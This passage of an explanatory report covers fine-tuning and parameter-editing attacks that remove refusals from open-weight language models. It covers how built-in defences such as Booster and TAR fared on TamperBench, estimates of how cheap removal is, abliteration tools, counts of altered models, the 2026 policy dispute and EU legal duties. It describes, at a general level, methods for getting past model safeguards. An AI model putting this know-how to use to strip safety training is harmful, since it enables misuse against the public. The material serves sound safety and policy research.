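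Suppose, with invented numbers, that h is 4.0 and one harmful step lowers it to 2.5, so the bracket is 1.5. If Booster shrinks the bracket to 0.3 and every later step is equally weak, an attacker needs five steps to achieve what one did before. But the formula accounts for only one step. It doesn't make later steps weak or limit how many an attacker can take.

Booster needs three gradient calculations per training step, where ordinary training needs one. The developer does this extra computation once, whereas a defence applied during fine-tuning adds computation to every customer's job. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, the average harmfulness of models with Booster was up to 17 points lower than with Vaccine and up to 20 points lower than with RepNoise, two earlier defences of the same kind. They acknowledge research in which RepNoise and TAR failed against some attacks, and they expect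 built-in defences in general to face attacks their designers did not foresee.

In TamperBench, Booster with its published settings made almost no difference. On the chat version of Llama 3 8B and on Qwen3-8B, the average score after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's. A fault in the new version of the code seems unlikely to be the cause, because in a check on Llama 2 7B the same code lowered the score after a fine-tuning attack from 0.18 to 0.03.

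Hossain and colleagues then gave the defences a better chance by weakening the attack. They used less training and only 2% harmful data, which would be 27 examples in a dataset of 1,350, because Booster's designers had assumed that only part of a dataset would be harmful. They searched for the defence settings that worked best against this attack, then let the attacker search again. They did this for Booster and for a simplified version of TAR in which the simulated attacker takes a single step.

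| Defence | Model | Score under the weakened attack | Score under the full LoRA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | From 0.56 to 0.07 | 0.82 or higher |
| Booster | Llama 3 8B, pretrained | From 0.56 to 0.41 | 0.82 or higher |
| Simplified TAR | Llama 3 8B, chat | From 0.39 to 0.22 | 0.82 or higher |

The 0.07 for Qwen3-8B is a good result, and the defence could help a fine-tuning service. A provider decides how long training lasts and can filter out much of the harmful data, so the attacks that get through may resemble the weakened attack. With an open-weight model, the attacker controls both the training length and the data, and the same defence gives practically no protection.

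The search also made the defences less damaging to accuracy. Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro accuracy of the chat version of Llama 3 8B by 14 points with its published settings and by 8 with the new ones, which is still a large drop for a defence that stops only weak attacks.

### Other defences built into the parameters

Hossain's team applied five more defences to the same three models, mostly with the settings from the original papers.

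| Defence | How it should work | Result against the full attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CRL | Groups the model's internal representations of harmful requests so closely that it can't give detailed answers | Average score within 0.04 of the undefended chat models |
| SDD | Trains fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that harmful fine-tuning also damages general ability | Average score within 0.04 of the undefended chat models |
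| RSN-Tune | Trains refusal into neurons that respond to harmful requests and matter little for other tasks | Average score within 0.04 of the undefended chat models |
| T-Vaccine | Disturbs the layers most important for safety during safety training, so that refusals learn to survive changes | Average score of 0.70 or higher on Llama models, which lost most of their ability |
| CTRL | Rewrites training data into wording the model finds more predictable | Average score of 0.70 or higher on Llama models, which lost most of their ability |

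T-Vaccine and CTRL reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is worse than random guessing. Many replies repeated an answer from the worked examples in the prompt. The CTRL method may not have caused the drop in its models, because ordinary training on the same data led to a similar drop. The T-Vaccine paper measured ability only after the model was fine-tuned for a customer's task, so the model may never have been meant for use before that fine-tuning.

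Unlike the other defences, SDD assumes that an attacker can make the model comply and aims to make the compliant model useless. When the researchers repeated one of SDD's original experiments, the defence held against fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples. With 50 or 100 examples, the model's general ability declined, as SDD's designers intended. But some configurations in the full attacks produced harmful answers and kept the loss of ability within 10%. Searching over configurations is especially effective against a defence like this, because the attacker needs only one that avoids the damage.

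CRL did help when the training was harmless. A version released by its developers had an average score of 0.26 afterwards, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. After malicious attacks, both averaged 0.85. Two members of Hossain's team had helped develop CRL, so they had no obvious motive to make it look bad.

These results are strongest for Booster and TAR. The other defences mostly used settings that suited their designers' experiments, and a search for better settings might improve them too. TamperBench also tests only whether models keep refusing, so it doesn't measure how well filtering hazardous material out of the pretraining data works.

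### The largest open models of 2026

The largest model in TamperBench has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024. The open models that worry governments are newer and far more capable, and public assessments mostly cover the unmodified versions.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust against jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. But it tested only attacks that change the prompt, and it added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can get around its safeguards, no matter how robust they are. Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, with its parameters due by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) dates from before the parameters were public and examines the model's cybersecurity capabilities rather than how well its refusals survive fine-tuning.

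The effect a fine-tuning attack could have depends on how often the released model already refuses, and refusal rates vary widely between tests. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a rival family of open models, gives both Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash a refusal rate of 96% on a set of safety questions about the United Arab Emirates. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused no offensive hacking tasks and no biology tasks with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't complete the hacking benchmark on it.

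These figures come from different models and different kinds of request, so they don't contradict each other. Models detect direct questions about causing harm most easily, while a technical task may look like ordinary professional work.

#### What tuning such a model might cost

The cost of running these models allows a rough estimate of the cost of removing their refusals, which the assessments by CAISI and AISI don't include. The Decoder reports that one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, which used 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

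The dataset that removed GPT-4's refusals in 2023 had 87,743 tokens, so three passes through it total about 263,000 tokens. Processing that many tokens would cost about 12 cents at GLM-5.2's rate in AISI's test. Training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so the estimated training cost is about 36 cents.

The true cost is probably higher. Long tests of this kind process much of the same text repeatedly, and providers often charge less for repeated text. Someone who fine-tunes a model also has to rent enough GPUs to hold all its parameters, and pay for the time spent loading them and fixing mistakes. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too low, the training would cost about $36, less than AISI paid to run its test on GLM-5.2 once.

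## 2026: ready-made models without refusals and the policy response

Someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals may not have to spend even $36, because other people have already altered many popular models and published them for free. People can also alter a model themselves with automatic tools that edit its parameters. These tools build on the 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that suppressing a single direction inside a model stops most of its refusals. They don't train on harmful answers, so no other model has to write any. Fine-tuning on a small dataset is now one of several ways to remove refusals from an open-weight model, and often not the easiest.

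In May 2026, the Financial Times used one of these tools to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model answered questions the original had refused, according to the newspaper's article, which also appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. The article does not report whether the answers were correct. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

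Editing a model to remove refusals can also change its other behavior. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared edited and original versions of Gemma and Qwen models on a forecasting task. The edited Gemma bet on a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the edited Qwen 7.4 points more often. Gemma also became less confident, while Qwen became more confident. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it doesn't show whether fine-tuning has smaller side effects.

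### How many altered models there are

The counts differ because they measure different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 models on one hosting platform. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers the same platform and separates newly altered models from repackaged copies, most of which are compressed to run on ordinary computers. NPR's report, published by WXXI News as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, counts only edited models. The last row of the table is a claim the toolmaker made to the Financial Times.

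| Source | What the figure covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | Altered models of all kinds, found in 2025 | 11,598 |
| 10a Labs | Newly altered models, January 2024 to early March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Repackaged copies, same period | 8,164 |
| NPR | Edited models in 2026 (about 600 in 2024) | over 6,000 |
| Toolmaker | Models altered with his tool, up to May 2026 | over 3,500 |

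The toolmaker's figure is hard to reconcile with the independent count. In the months for which 10a Labs gives a share, his tool accounted for a little over half of newly altered models. At that share, it would have produced roughly 800 by early March. He may have counted repackaged copies, and the researchers' search may have missed some models. They also used a language model to classify what they found, and no human checked the results.

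The trend is more reliable than the totals because the researchers measured it the same way throughout. People published about 89 newly altered models a month before the tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. People are altering newer models too. According to *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026), a US startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards at the end of August, the same month Z.ai released the original.

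Taking down an altered model has little effect once other people have copied it. Altered models had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies each, usually under someone else's account. One account with 936 copies disappeared from the platform after 10a Labs collected its data, but other copies remain elsewhere. Three accounts produced 52% of the repackaged copies, so acting against a few large redistributors would affect more of the supply than acting against individual producers. Doing so would not remove files that people have already saved.

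### What the downloads do not show

The toolmaker also claimed 13 million downloads, or about 3,700 per model. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, the average was much higher, at 15,461, but a few models accounted for a large share of the downloads. The tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so the top ten together had at least 14% of the total.

Neither figure measures the number of users. One person may download the same model several times or never open it, and a single download can supply a service with thousands of users. Download figures also don't show what people asked, whether the answers were correct, or whether people could have found the same information elsewhere. The models run on people's own computers, where the developer can't see the requests.

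Many altered models are small. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries had 3 to 8 billion parameters, a size that can run on laptops but limits how much help the models can add. A model labeled as having no refusals may still refuse some requests. 10a Labs cite a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which altered models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, but a pilot test described by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found almost no safeguards left in edited models.

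There is little evidence about how people actually use altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended them. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious, including tools for fraud and malware, and the rest as ambiguous. NPR describes a few worrying cases, including a supporter of the Islamic State who claimed to have used an altered model to research explosives. It also describes legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of possible attacks. These reports show that some people want altered models for harmful purposes, but not how much additional harm the models have caused.

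### Where fine-tuning still matters

The small-dataset attack remains relevant for closed models because customers of a fine-tuning service can't edit the parameters directly. The spread of models without refusals may even help attackers, who can use them to write the training answers. Zhan and colleagues did this in 2023 to remove GPT-4's refusals, and far more such models are now available. But the provider still runs its own checks and can withdraw a tuned model that fails them.

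*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) draws the same distinction, noting that safety training can also be removed from closed models, but that removal is far cheaper, and irreversible, once the weights are public. A ban on editing tools would also not stop companies from accidentally weakening a model's refusals when they train it on harmless data.

### The dispute over open weights

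In July 2026 this technical problem became part of a larger political argument. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the leading American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) attributes the industry's response to Kimi K3's arrival rather than to the spread of altered models.

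In response, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter dated 24 July, urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among the first to sign. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), although both offer mostly closed models.

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and let organisations adapt models without depending on one supplier. They also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to find and fix weaknesses. Outside researchers can examine an open model for faults that its developer missed, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released, and that modified versions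 are hard to trace or reverse.

The research on fine-tuning attacks supports the scientific part of this case. Nearly all the experiments on why refusals disappear, and the main comparison of built-in defences, depended on models whose parameters outsiders could inspect and change. The letter's comparison with open-source software is weaker. Most users of ordinary software want flaws fixed, but a person who has deliberately removed a model's refusals has no reason to install a version that restores them.

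Anthropic did not sign. In a reply on Anthropic's website, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He worried that safeguards and monitoring are difficult to apply to open models, and that nobody can withdraw a model after its release. He also disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. For example, he feared that a capable model might help someone create a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence would take years to develop and distribute.

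Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Both sides have commercial interests, since many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

Scholars and governments have also argued against broad restrictions. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the NTIA, a US government agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act if necessary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also opposes restricting access, though it accepts that fine-tuning can remove safeguards with minimal computing power. It favours several partial measures, including tests before release and ways to trace a model's output.

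The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the British government commissioned and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led, states that open weights are useful for research but impossible to recall, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of closed models. One approach it discusses is to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from existing models and other technology. This resembles the "added help" calculation for a single user, applied to society as a whole. An earlier update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, judged technical protections for open models still immature.

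Testing a model only as released would miss much of the risk from later fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore includes deliberate retraining among the methods for testing worst-case misuse. OpenAI tested gpt-oss this way in 2025, and similar tests could replace some of the argument over open weights with evidence about particular releases.

### The legal duties of someone who alters a model

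The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as documenting its training. Providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, must also assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) address when someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider.

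The European Commission's test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original training's computing power as an indication of such a change. For a given model, computing power is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Three passes through the 340 examples that removed GPT-4's refusals come to about 263,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their small models on 550 billion tokens, a third of which is about 183 billion. Even for models that small, the attack would need about 700,000 times as many tokens to reach the threshold.

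If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ calculations. A common estimate is six calculations per parameter for each token of training. For a model with a trillion parameters, the same attack would need

6 × 10¹² × 263,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁸

calculations, about one two-millionth of the threshold. Editing the parameters involves no training on harmful answers at all, so a measure based on training compute is an even poorer fit.

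The one-third figure is only indicative, so a regulator could still argue that removing refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk. But the guidelines also support the opposite view, since the European Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a capable model from the systemic-risk category. This suggests that the category depends on what the model can do, not on how often it refuses. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, the Commission will assess significant change case by case.

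Regulators face a further obstacle in reaching hobbyists. Under the Act, a model is on the market only if someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A company that sells access to an altered model clearly meets this condition, but a person who uploads one as a hobby may not.

The original developer is easier to hold responsible. The European Commission justifies its threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. But developers have been able to foresee since 2023 that a small dataset can remove refusals, so the developer of a model with systemic risk would have difficulty leaving this out of a risk assessment. For fine-tuning services, the guidelines suggest that responsibility may depend on who controls the weights, which would usually be the provider.

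Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also ask providers to recall a model from the market, though a recall can't retrieve downloaded copies. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when discussions aren't enough.

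Other rules target particular harms, regardless of how much computing power a modification used. From 2 December 2026, the EU will prohibit AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual depictions of identifiable people without their consent. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the ban also applies to systems placed on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such output. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it does little to restrict a text model that explains how to commit fraud.

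Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, compare broader policy options for managing the risks of model modification. Direct rules for everyone who modifies a model would cover a very large and varied group, including many small firms. Rules for the original developers are easier to enforce, but they can't prevent every dangerous modification and might lead developers to restrict useful ones. Williams et al. recommend voluntary guidance for both groups and duties on original developers to reduce the risks from modification. They recommend that governments add targeted duties for modifiers only if those measures leave an unacceptable risk.

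A 2026 US House bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A shutdown order could stop a model running on a company's own computers, including one fine-tuned there by a customer, but the government would have to act on an open-weight model before its release.
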